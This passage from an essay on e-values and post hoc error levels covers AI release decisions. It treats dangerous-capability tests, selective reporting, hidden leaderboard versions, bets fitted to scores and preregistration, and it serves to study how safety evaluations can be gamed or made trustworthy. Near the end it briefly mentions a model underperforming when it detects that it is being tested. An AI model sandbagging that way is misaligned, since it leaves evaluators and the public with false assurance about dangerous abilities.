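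In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to demonstrate it. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but only 58% of the time in the worst of the 28 categories. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. All these tests used a level of 0.05 fixed in advance. An auditor could in principle choose the level after seeing the results, provided she based it on the total when she stopped.

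The next two methods allow only early stopping. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a language model's score on a benchmark without marking every answer. It picks questions that are likely to be informative, uses a cheaper model's guesses for the rest, and corrects for the uneven selection. It stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. It needed 54–62% fewer marked answers than earlier methods. The interval excludes any score that the bets have rejected at any point, so the error level must be fixed beforehand.

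*CELEUS* saves the most when there is a large pool of questions. If the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the pool, the interval has to be wider, especially when the pool is small. If the evaluator sets aside half of a 5% error level for this, the extra margin is about 1.5 percentage points on either side for a pool of 10,000 questions. For a pool of 50 tasks, like those in the fictional report, it is about 21 points, which would make the interval useless.

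Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, apply similar bets to programs that improve themselves. In each round, the program proposes several edited versions of itself and keeps at most one. Their method, BranchCert, reads the scores in random order and stops when it can identify a good enough version or conclude that there is none. It can require a gain on some tasks and no loss on others, so a developer could include safety tests among the requirements. In six recorded runs, in which a small language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert reached every verdict after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, and no verdict was wrong. A variant of BranchCert that assumed the worst about every unread score read 39.9%.

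BranchCert fixes its error level in advance and divides it among the rounds, so each round in a long series gets very little. Its guarantee that a passing edit beats the old version covers only the fixed set of tasks, not new ones. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also fixes its level. It tests the null hypothesis that a setting is unsafe and limits the probability of ever certifying a setting too early.

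The tutorial by Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, covers how to choose settings for a finished model, such as the strictness of a safety filter. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above a tolerated limit. The method returns a list of the settings for which it can reject this hypothesis, while controlling either the FWER or the FDR. A sequential version uses e-processes to reduce the number of labelled examples needed. The user normally states the acceptable error probability first, but an appendix on the properties of e-values also covers post hoc validity. Of the methods that produce a list, this is the closest in form to the fictional report, with filter settings in place of risk areas. To choose the level after seeing the results, a user would have to use the e-values themselves instead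 of a fixed threshold and report the level that the chosen list requires.

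## Which mistakes in a release decision the guarantee covers

A developer can mistakenly release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Post hoc validity limits only one of these mistakes, and the choice of null hypothesis determines which. The limit also holds on average over many reports, not for each one, and is relative to an error level that the developer may have chosen.

### False alarms and false reassurance

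In the fictional report, the null hypothesis was that the model is dangerous. Suppose the developer instead tests the null hypothesis that the model succeeds on at most 5% of hacking tasks, and bets that the true rate is 20%. Rejecting the null hypothesis would now be a warning that the model may be dangerous. The stake quadruples with each success and shrinks by about 16% with each failure, so eight successes in 50 tasks give an e-value of 48.

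That is enough for an alarm at 0.05. But a developer who wants to avoid one can pick a level of 0.02, which requires an e-value of 50, and report that the test found nothing. This does not violate the guarantee, because a report without a rejection adds zero to the expected ratio. The developer can avoid an alarm after any result by picking a low enough level. With nine successes, it would have to be below 0.0044, and with ten, below about 0.0009.

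At a fixed level of 0.05, this test would raise an alarm for 81% of models with a true rate of 20%. A developer who always lowers the level enough to avoid an alarm will never raise one, even for these models, and so will have no false alarms. It can even present the lower level as a stricter standard.

Chugg and colleagues deliberately limit false rejections first and compare tests on missed detections only afterwards, following Neyman and Pearson. Whoever designs the test therefore has to choose the null hypothesis so that wrongly rejecting it is the worse mistake.

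### Making danger the null hypothesis

If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, rejecting it is reassuring, and a higher level makes rejection easier. The developer is therefore tempted to raise the level. Post hoc validity covers that choice, but it does not determine which levels are low enough for a release. If the true success rate is exactly 20%, the developer could "clear" the model every time, at whatever level the e-value supports, and the expected ratio would be exactly 1. Some of those levels would be absurd, since ten successes would require a level above 1,000, but a hurried reader might accept a clearance at 0.45 after five successes.

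A release rule therefore needs a highest acceptable level, fixed before testing. If that cap is c, a dangerous model passes only when its e-value reaches 1/c, and the probability of that is at most c. The cap brings back an ordinary error probability, and the developer can still report a lower level when the evidence allows it. With the bet on 5% from the fictional report, different caps would work out as follows:

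| Highest level allowed | Most successes allowed in 50 | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 20% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.6% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 1.9% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.8% | 96% |

The chances of clearing a dangerous model are well below the caps because this test is conservative. Other valid e-values come closer to the caps. For example, an e-value that equals 2 half the time and zero otherwise would clear half of all dangerous models under a cap of 0.50.

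This approach also requires an inconclusive test to count against release. If a policy treats a model as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise, testing the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous changes little, because the developer can release the model without rejecting that hypothesis.

Finally, someone has to justify the 20% cut-off, just as researchers have to justify the margin in equivalence testing. According to Koobs and Koning, international guidelines from 1998 and 2000 for clinical trials tell researchers to set that margin in advance, transparently and conservatively, using statistical reasoning and clinical judgement.

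### One number for both directions

Another reply is to use evidence that is valid in both directions. Koning defines a double post hoc p-value in an appendix. It is a post hoc p-value for the null hypothesis, and its reciprocal is a post hoc p-value for the alternative. This means 1/p must average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and p must average at most 1 when the alternative is true.

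A likelihood ratio between two specific distributions has this property, as long as they agree on which results are possible. Let p be p0(Y)/p1(Y), the probability of the result under the null hypothesis divided by its probability under the alternative. Its reciprocal is a likelihood ratio against the null hypothesis, and therefore an e-value. Swapping the two distributions gives the other half:

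average of p under the alternative = Σ p1(y) × p0(y)/p1(y) = 1.

The fictional report already contains such a number. With a dangerous rate of 20% and a safe rate of 5%, three successes give p = 0.020, which supports a clearance at that level. Eight successes give p = 48, whose reciprocal, 0.021, supports an alarm. The developer can choose which hypothesis to reject after seeing the score. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so only one of the two verdicts would be a mistake, and that verdict's guarantee applies.

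At a level of 0.05 in both directions, the 50-task test gives these results:

| True success rate | Cleared (0–3 successes) | No verdict (4–7) | Alarm (8 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 25% | 63% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 18% | 81% |

The developer could still suppress an alarm by lowering the level, but the absence of an alarm would not count as a clearance. With eight successes, a clearance would require a level of 48.

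The guarantees require the developer to specify a safe rate as well as a dangerous one. They cover models with true rates above 20% or below 5%, but are no use for models in between. For a model with a true rate of 10%, neither "below 20%" nor "above 5%" would be a false verdict, and the developer still has to decide whether to release it.

Narrowing the gap between the safe and dangerous rates makes the test weaker. If the developer calls 10% safe instead of 5%, a test on the same 50 tasks clears only 25% of models at the safe rate and raises an alarm for 42% of those at the dangerous rate. Splitting the stake between 5% and 10% was a sensible hedge in the fictional report, but here the protection against false alarms would then hold only on average over those two rates.

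Koning adds that the constant 1 is also a double post hoc p-value, so a test can have this property and still be uninformative. The property is an extra guarantee for a test that is already good.

### An average over many reports

Even with the right null hypothesis, post hoc validity limits an average. Koning (2026), in *Axioms for validity*, asks whether another definition would be better and proves that only the expected ratio satisfies three conditions:

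1. Validity depends only on how often each decision is reported.
2. It agrees with ordinary validity when the level is fixed.
3. If the analyst picks among several levels at random, without using the data, the result is valid when the test is valid at each of those levels and invalid when it is invalid at each.

Some papers instead require the probability of a false rejection to be at most the average level. This violates the first condition, because the average includes levels from studies that rejected nothing. The requirement is also too easy to meet, because an analyst can choose the level after seeing her ordinary p-value. If the p-value is 0.10 or lower, she can set the level equal to it and reject. Otherwise, she can set the level just below the p-value and not reject. When the null hypothesis is true, she rejects 10% of the time, well below her average level of about 0.5.

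The three conditions are a good argument for the expected ratio as an extension of ordinary testing. They do not show that a long-run average is what people need from a release decision. Vovk calculates how long the run has to be. Let N be the number of reports and a the lowest level that any report with a discovery may state. Then for any positive ε,

P(average ratio ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ exp(−a × N × ε² / (2 + 2ε/3)).

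The bound needs this floor because one false clearance at a level of 0.001 adds 1,000 to the sum, which could outweigh hundreds of correct reports. A developer whose e-values support a lower level can report the floor instead.

With a floor of 0.05 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is exp(−0.01875N), which falls to 0.05 at the 160 reports mentioned earlier. Other floors and targets give:

| Lowest level reported | Reports needed for an average ratio below 2 | Reports needed for an average ratio below 1.5 |
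|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 799 | 2,797 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 560 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 280 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 140 |

All these figures are for 95% confidence and are somewhat cautious. For example, about 80 reports are enough in the simple case where each report contains one exact test at 0.05 and every model is dangerous. The expected number of false clearances is then four, and the chance of eight or more, which would bring the average ratio to at least 2, is 4.7%.

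Eighty reports is still a lot. Anthropic's conclusions described earlier cover four models between February and November 2026. At five such reports a year, a developer would need 32 years to reach 160. After ten reports at a level of 0.05, Vovk's bound ensures only that the average ratio is below about 7, which would allow 35% of clearances to be false. For a single report, the bound ensures nothing, because the ratio cannot exceed 20 anyway.

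Pooling reports from several developers would be faster. Vovk's bound allows the studies to differ and to build on earlier results, but each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. A developer that reuses its 50 tasks would probably break this condition. If the first draw contained unusually hard tasks, every later model tested on them would also look safer than it is. A pooled average can also hide a careless developer. If one company's supposed e-values average 1.5 for dangerous models and another's average 0.5, equal numbers of reports from the two would average 1 and meet the guarantee together.

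Long-run averages suit decisions that people make often and can reverse, such as choosing genes for further study. If one false clearance could cause a catastrophe, many correct reports afterwards would not make up for it. A cap on the level helps because it limits the probability of clearing a dangerous model in a single release.

### Who chooses the level and who bears the loss

In Grünwald's version of the theory, the error level should be ℓ/L, where ℓ is the limit on the expected loss and L is the loss from clearing a dangerous model. He suggests setting ℓ to the loss from doing nothing when action was needed, which in a release decision is the loss from holding back a safe model.

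Suppose holding back a safe model would cost 100 million dollars and releasing a dangerous one would do 100 billion dollars of damage. The level should then be 0.001. But if the developer expects to pay for only one billion dollars of the damage, the same formula gives 0.10. In the hacking test with the bet on 5%, a level of 0.001 allows at most one success in 50, while a level of 0.10 allows up to four. At 0.10, the developer's own expected loss from a dangerous model is at most 100 million dollars, but the guarantee allows total expected damage of up to 10 billion dollars.

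This conflict does not arise in the usual examples, where the person who chooses the stakes also bears the loss from a mistake. Chugg and colleagues, for instance, describe a funder who decides how much to invest in a new drug based on an early trial, and who loses the investment if the drug doesn't work. When an AI developer chooses the error level, much of the loss may fall on people who had no say in the choice.

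There is still a strong case for flexibility, because stakes change after testing begins. Someone may publish a way around the model's safeguards, which makes a false clearance worse, and a developer bound to the level it chose in March may then have one that is too lenient by June. Or a rival may release a similar model, so that holding this one back prevents less harm. Ordinary testing allows a change of level for reasons unrelated to the data, but outsiders can rarely confirm that the reasons were unrelated. Grünwald calls the process "murky", because nobody knows which options the decision-maker would have considered if the results had been different. With e-values, nobody needs to know this.

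The objection is that the developer has a motive to notice some changes more than others. If its model narrowly fails, it will look for reasons why a false clearance would be less harmful than it had thought. The guarantee still holds, but it limits only the loss that the developer declares. Moving from 0.05 to 0.50 means declaring that a false clearance would cause a loss of 2ℓ instead of 20ℓ, which doesn't make the people who would be harmed any safer. Validity depends only on how often each decision is reported, so it is the same whether a regulator or a hurried developer sets the level.

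The developer could also change ℓ by arguing that the loss from delay has grown. If it could set ℓ after seeing the scores, it could clear any model, so ℓ has to be independent of the data. With five successes and a loss of 20 times the original ℓ, it would only have to argue that the loss from delay is nine times what it had assumed. A rival's release could be a legitimate reason to revise ℓ, but only if the developer would have made the same revision after a better score. This is hard to check when developers already cite competitive pressure as a reason for loosening their rules.

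These arguments conflict less if someone other than the developer chooses the level. The developer could publish its e-values, and a regulator, a customer and an insurer could each apply a level that reflects what they stand to lose. The proof covers all of them at once because it holds for every level on the same data. This arrangement keeps most of the benefit of choosing levels after seeing the results, but it fails to protect the public if the developer still makes the release decision and nobody else can enforce a stricter level.

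### When release is worth more than the test costs

A regulator who sets the error level also has to consider what the developer gains from approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug company that pays 10 million dollars for a trial. The regulator approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth 100 million dollars, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose 5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth 1 billion, the same company expects to gain 40 million. If companies then ran trials on 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective, although the error level would still be 5%.

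Ramdas and Wang conclude that ordinary testing is not incentive compatible, meaning that it does not discourage people who already know the null hypothesis is true from running the experiment. One solution, which *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits to Tetenov, is to base the level on the cost of the experiment and the benefit of approval. In the example, the level could be at most 10 million divided by a billion, or 0.01. So the more a company gains from approval, the lower its level should be, though a company choosing its own level would be tempted to set a higher one.

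Bates and colleagues propose a more flexible contract, in which the regulator offers a menu of rules that each set a maximum profit based on the trial results. The company picks one rule before paying for the trial. Ineffective products are unprofitable on average exactly when each rule, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. The maximum profit therefore rises with the strength of the evidence, without anyone choosing an error level after seeing the results. A regulator might apply this by limiting how widely the company can sell the product, as in the drug example in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026).

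For an AI model, the equivalent would be a staged release with a cap on profit. If the evaluation cost 10 million dollars, four successes would give an e-value of 10.6 and a profit cap of 106 million, and two successes would give an e-value of 239 and a cap of 2.39 billion. If the model were at the dangerous level, the licence would be worth, on average, at most the 10 million the developer had paid for the evaluation.

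The comparison with drugs has limits. The contract deters companies that know or suspect their product is bad, but an AI developer may sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safe. AI developers also spend most of the money on training, before the evaluation starts. If the regulator counts only the cost of the evaluation, the profit caps may be too low for safe models to recover their training costs. If it counts training as well, the caps are higher, but a developer that has already trained a dangerous model has less to lose by submitting it for evaluation. Capping profit also doesn't limit the damage a model can do, so the regulator would still need to set a maximum error level based on the harm to everyone else.

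## How selective reporting breaks the guarantee

Xu and colleagues showed that an analyst whose e-values do not depend on the level can choose the list, the error measure and the level after seeing the results, as long as every test enters the calculation. She can also give a regulator a short list at a low level and a customer a longer list at a higher level.

In the fictional report, the developer cleared the model for biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking at a level of 0.052. The developer could leave unsupervised work off the list of clearances but had to keep that test in the calculation, where its low e-value of 2.23 raises the level for the other areas. With only the other three e-values, closed e-BH would clear the same areas at 0.031. That level would be right if the developer had planned only three tests from the start, but it is too low if the developer dropped the fourth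 test after seeing its score.

The guarantee requires the average e-value of the true null hypotheses to have an expected value of at most 1. If the developer keeps only the high e-values, that expected value can be far above 1.

### Omitted tests

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a model that is dangerous in every respect tested. Each e-value is 20 with probability 0.05 and zero otherwise, so its expected value is 1. The developer then publishes the best result as if it were the only one. The chance that at least one e-value is 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and in those cases the developer falsely clears the model at a level of 0.05. The expected ratio of error to level is 0.64 × 20, or about 12.8.

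Reporting all 20 e-values restores the guarantee. If one of them equals 20 and the rest are zero, the lowest level for clearing that area is 20/(1 × 20) = 1, which is no evidence. If k of them equal 20, the level for clearing those k areas is 1/k. Every clearance is false here, so the FDP is 1 and its ratio to the level is k. The expected value of k is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the expected ratio is also 1.

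A reader can repair the report without seeing the missing results if she knows how many there are. She can count each missing e-value as zero, and because e-values are never negative, this never makes the error level too low. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives a similar rule for e-BH that has no analogue for p-values. If K tests were run, an analyst can pick any S of them and keep the FDR at or below α, as long as each chosen test's e-value is above K/(Sα).

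Suppose the fictional developer had tested 12 areas, published four results and admitted only that there were eight others. These are the closed e-BH levels:

| Areas cleared | If there were only four tests | With eight more counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Biology, chemistry | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| Biology, chemistry, hacking | 0.052 | 0.28 |
| All four | 0.112 | 1.01 |

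The evidence on biology still holds after accounting for the missing tests, but most of the evidence on hacking does not. The count of tests has to include every one the developer might have reported, even any it abandoned because the model was doing too well.

The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, which *The Waves and the Sigmas* (2016) reproduces, says researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all their decisions about collecting data, all their analyses and every p-value they computed. For a developer with confidential results, the number of hypotheses is probably the easiest of these to disclose.

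Readers need to know the total number of results even when a large share of them is published. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a researcher who compares two algorithms on many datasets and reports only some of the results. Even if he has to report half, he can claim an improvement that doesn't exist. For example, suppose there is no real difference on 20 datasets and each result is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The best ten results will average about 0.77, and an ordinary one-sided test on those ten would give a p-value of about 0.008. More datasets make the problem worse, because the best half still averages nearly 0.8 while the test becomes more sensitive.

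Leaving out results also matters when a developer repeats a test. If the model succeeds on 4 tasks in one batch of 50 and on 6 in the next, the e-values are 10.6 and 0.47, and their product is about 5. A developer that reports only the first batch roughly doubles its apparent evidence.

### Several analyses of the same data

A developer can run one test, disclose it and still have several results to choose from. Suppose 2 of the 50 hacking tasks crash because of a fault in the test software. The model succeeds on 3 of the other 48, which gives an e-value of 35.7 with the bet on a 5% success rate. The developer could stop there or rerun the two tasks. If it reruns them and the model succeeds on one, the e-value falls to 10.6.

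Either rule would have been valid if the developer had fixed it beforehand and the crashes had nothing to do with the model's ability. Reporting whichever e-value is larger is not valid. A model with a true rate of 20% has a 64% chance of failing both reruns, which would multiply the e-value by 1.41. Otherwise the e-value would fall, and the developer would ignore the reruns. The expected value of the larger e-value is therefore 0.64 × 1.41 + 0.36 × 1, or 1.26.

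The average of the two e-values, here about 23.1, is valid and supports a level of 0.043, while the larger e-value alone would appear to support 0.028. The developer can give one analysis more weight than the other if it sets the weights in advance. *E-values* (2019) proves that the plain average is essentially the best rule that treats all e-values alike, in that whenever another such rule gives a combined value above 1, the average is at least as large. Ramdas and Wang mention that the geometric mean is also valid but never better.

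Once again, the reader only needs to know how many analyses the developer ran. If the developer ran five and published the one with the largest e-value, the reader can safely divide that e-value by five, because the average of all five e-values cannot be lower than the result.

### A bet fitted to the score

With 4 successes in 50 tasks, the fictional developer's bet on 5% gives an e-value of 10.6, while a bet fitted to the observed rate of 8% gives 15.9. If the developer switches to the second bet after seeing the score, the post hoc p-value falls from 0.094 to 0.063. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls this "e-hacking" and warns that e-values neither legitimise nor prevent it.

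The damage depends on how many bets the developer could choose from. Suppose it picks the better of two bets, one on a rate of 5% and one on 10%. The 5% bet pays more when there are three successes or fewer, and the 10% bet pays more otherwise. If the model's true rate is 20%, the part of a bet's expected payout that comes from a given set of results equals the probability of those results at the rate the developer bet on. The chance of three successes or fewer is 0.76 at a rate of 5%, and the chance of four or more is 0.75 at a rate of 10%, so the expected payout is 1.51. If the developer can pick any rate up to 20%, the expected payout is about 3.5, as calculated earlier. A developer that admitted to this and divided its payout of 15.9 by 3.5 would be left with less than 5, so it would have done better to keep its original bet.

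Besides looking for a dated record of the bet, readers can partly check the bet itself. If it maximises the expected logarithm of the payout, they can infer which alternative the analyst had in mind, and a journal editor can reject a proposed study if that "implied alternative" is implausible. Similarly, a reader might be suspicious if an analyst bet on exactly 8% and the score was then exactly 8%.

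A standards body could go further and set one bet for all developers, such as half the stake on 5% and half on 10%. Like the customary 0.05 level for p-values, a common bet would prevent developers from adapting the choice to their own data. A developer whose tasks suited the bet badly would lose some power. Developers would still have to publish their raw scores so that readers could calculate the e-values themselves.

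### Reports that never appear

The guarantee is about an average that includes studies that reject nothing, so readers see a different average if those studies go unpublished. Suppose a developer runs an exact test at a level of 0.05 on many dangerous models and publishes a report only when the test clears a model. Over all the tests, the average ratio of error to level is 1. In the published reports, every clearance is false because all the models are dangerous, so the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20 each time.

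This kind of selection could happen even if no one intends to mislead. A company that holds back a model after a worrying test may see no reason to publish a report on it.

Other fields show how large the effect of unpublished results can be. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) covers more than 68,000 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. After a correction for selective publication, the median probability that an effect exists changed as follows:

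| Field | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 99.9% | 29.7% |
| Psychology | 98.9% | 55.7% |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% | 70.7% |
| Medicine | 38.0% | 29.7% |

These figures depend on the statistical model used for the correction, and nobody has a comparable collection of AI safety tests. Still, the figures suggest that a literature can be very misleading even when the individual studies are honest.

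A public list of the evaluations that a developer has started repairs the guarantee. If the list shows 20 evaluations and the only clearance is a false one at 0.05, the average ratio is 20/20 = 1. Readers can count a missing report as zero if it contained no clearance, and they can fairly assume it contained none because developers have the least reason to hide clearances.

Some results appear too late to be useful. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that 87% of the evaluations developers reported came out with the model's release. Among the few later ones, fairness results for GPT-3.5 took a year and a half, and environmental impact figures for two other models took roughly six to eighteen months. By then, many people may already have been using the models.

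### The best of several models

Developers usually have several versions of a model to choose from. The best-documented case of choosing among them comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

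Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was noise. It added that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. LMArena is right about the noise, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores benefits from noise. The margins of error were about ±20 points. If these were 95% intervals, the best score among 27 identical copies with independent errors would be about 22 points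 too high on average.

By April 2026, the site, now called Arena, required companies to confirm in writing that they would release the same version it had tested. It removes a model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ (Arena, 2026). This stops a company from swapping models after the test, but it does not show how many other versions the company tried.

An outsider who does not know the number of versions can still ask how many would be enough to explain a model's lead. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate this for a company's lead over one fixed rival. They assume the worst case under the null hypothesis, in which every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. If the k leads are independent, the chance that the best exceeds z standard errors is

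1 − Φ(z)^k,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A single version needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors to be significant at 0.05, and the best of 27 independent ones needs about 2.9.

Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing as many independent models. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, and the minimum lead needed ranges from about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. One top-ranked model on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, had a lead of 2.61 standard errors. With 27 hidden versions, that lead would be enough to support the claim that the model is better only if every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after a more cautious adjustment. Another model's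 lead of 3.01 was large enough under all the main adjustments, while a third model's lead of 1.81 would be too small with just three hidden versions.

The correlation is hard to estimate even for someone who has all the versions. In one family that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, 0.46 when they averaged two benchmarks the way the leaderboard does, and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects, instead of single questions, as the random sample.

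Hidden versions hardly matter for most of the leaderboard, because 391 of the 394 leads over the next-ranked rival were too small to be significant even without any selection. The method assumes that the company fixed its set of versions in advance, so it does not cover a company that builds new versions in response to its scores. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of versions and a record of how the company fixed the set.

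Developers testing for dangerous abilities are tempted to report low scores. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 20% on the hacking tasks, and tests each on its own random batch of 50 tasks. With the e-value test from the fictional report and a highest allowed level of 0.05, each version has a 0.6% chance of a false clearance, and the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. With an ordinary test at 0.05, those chances are 4.8% and about 74%. If the developer chooses a version first and then tests it on fresh tasks, the chance of a false clearance returns to 0.6% with the e-value test and 4.8% with the ordinary test.

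Prompts need different treatment, because anyone misusing the model will look for the prompt that works best. Suppose the developer tries three prompts, and the model succeeds on 2, 4 and 6 of the 50 tasks. The e-values are 239, 10.6 and 0.47. The null hypothesis is that the model reaches 20% with at least one of these prompts. The smallest e-value is valid for that hypothesis, since it can't exceed the e-value for whichever prompt reaches 20%. At 0.47, it supports a clearance only at a level above 2. Reporting the average would be wrong, because the three e-values are for different null hypotheses.

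If a model performs below its ability when it detects that it is being tested, its scores are wrong, and no choice of error level can correct them.

### What developers are known to leave out

An outsider cannot count tests that a developer never mentioned, so most of the evidence concerns gaps in what developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how the evaluators prompted the model. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, outsiders gave these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

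These results cover AI benchmarks in general, so they are limited evidence about tests for weapons or hacking. Failing to report a setting is also a smaller problem than failing to report a test, but it makes selection harder to detect, because a reader who does not know which prompt the developer used cannot ask how the other prompts performed.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a related gap in model reports. In some reports, developers claim that a model scores above the human average without specifying which humans. Others include no human comparison where one would be highly relevant. This lets a developer decide after the test what a score means.

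Outsiders may have the least access to the most important safety tests. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies based safety decisions on internal testing, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews is a very small sample, and none was about weapons or hacking. However, Li and colleagues also cite earlier research that found companies rarely share such internal tools.

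The direction of the bias depends on who is reporting. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, developers may emphasise the defences they tested and omit attacks they did not try or results that are awkward to disclose. Selective reporting can also affect academic papers on attacks, and the survey warns against treating either literature as an unbiased census. Readers cannot fix the problem by averaging the two, because nobody knows how strong either bias is.

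In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the promises in 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most had no dedicated executive for risk.

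Low scores for written commitments don't show that companies hide results. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that what companies do may differ from what they have written, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. But internal auditors could check whether the report includes every test, and most of these companies had not promised to involve any.

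### Whether late levels reduce the motive to hide results

Koning hopes that post hoc levels will reduce the p-hacking and unpublished results that a fixed threshold encourages. A post hoc p-value doesn't have to fall below a fixed threshold, so a researcher who gets 0.07 can report that value.

This seems plausible for unpublished studies. A result that falls short also remains useful, because a developer with an e-value of 10.6 can multiply it by the e-value from a new batch of tasks. With a fixed error level, the same developer might have been tempted to discard the first batch and start again.

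The argument is weaker for adjusting the analysis. A lower post hoc p-value is still better than a higher one, so any increase in the e-value helps the analyst. At a fixed level of 0.05, an analyst gains little by lowering an ordinary p-value from 0.03 to 0.02, but one who uses an e-value always gains by fitting the bet to the score.

Release decisions also reintroduce a pass/fail threshold, because they need a highest acceptable level fixed in advance. With a limit of 0.07, the honest e-value of 10.6 would fail and the fitted 15.9 would pass. The developer's main motive is to sell the model, and a more graded statistic does not reduce that motive. Koning argues from how incentives ought to work and presents no data on whether people who use post hoc levels hide fewer results.

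### Registering tests in advance

Preregistration means filing a dated plan with an outside party before collecting the data. For a safety test, the plan would list the tasks, prompts, scoring rules, bets and number of tests, but it could leave the error level open. The plan addresses omitted tests, multiple analyses and bets fitted to the data, because readers can compare the report with it.

Preregistration has a weakness here, because a developer can run the test first and register the plan afterwards. In most sciences, preregistration works because the data do not exist yet, but anyone with access to a language model can run it at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for researchers who use language models to label data. The researcher settles the method on existing models, registers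 it with rules for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model released.

The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (which should be none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. In about 73% of cases on both questions, the false effect disappeared with the next model. In a preregistered trial, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the next.

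An AI developer could adapt this by registering its safety tests before it finishes training the model they are for. The protection would probably be weaker, because any method that produced misleadingly low scores on the old model might carry over to the new one. When Thomas and colleagues looked at models from a single company, the closest match to a developer testing its own next model, the false effect still disappeared at least half the time.

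A fixed plan can also be bad for safety, because the test will underestimate what the new model can do if the registered prompts suit it poorly. The plan should therefore let evaluators add prompts later, provided the developer reports the smallest e-value, so that extra prompts can make a clearance harder to get but never easier.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that journals ask authors whether they registered the study, why not if they didn't, and how many configurations they tested. Unregistered results would count as exploratory. An evaluation report could use the same label for any test the developer added after seeing other scores.

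Preregistration alone does not force anyone to publish. A journal editor can agree in advance to publish a registered study whatever it finds, which removes the selection among reports. AI developers publish their own reports, so a regulator or another outside body would have to make that commitment for them.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can keep the full record of tests, so that the developer does not control which results are recorded. This is rare for published benchmark results. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The gaps may come from different settings as well as from selection, but they show that a second evaluation often gives a noticeably different score.

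Using an outside evaluator does not by itself prevent selective reporting. Chatbot Arena was an outside evaluator, but it made the selection possible by letting companies withdraw scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that it publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. For safety tests, a contract could similarly let the evaluator publish at least the number of tests and all the scores. Task details could stay confidential where they would help someone build a weapon.

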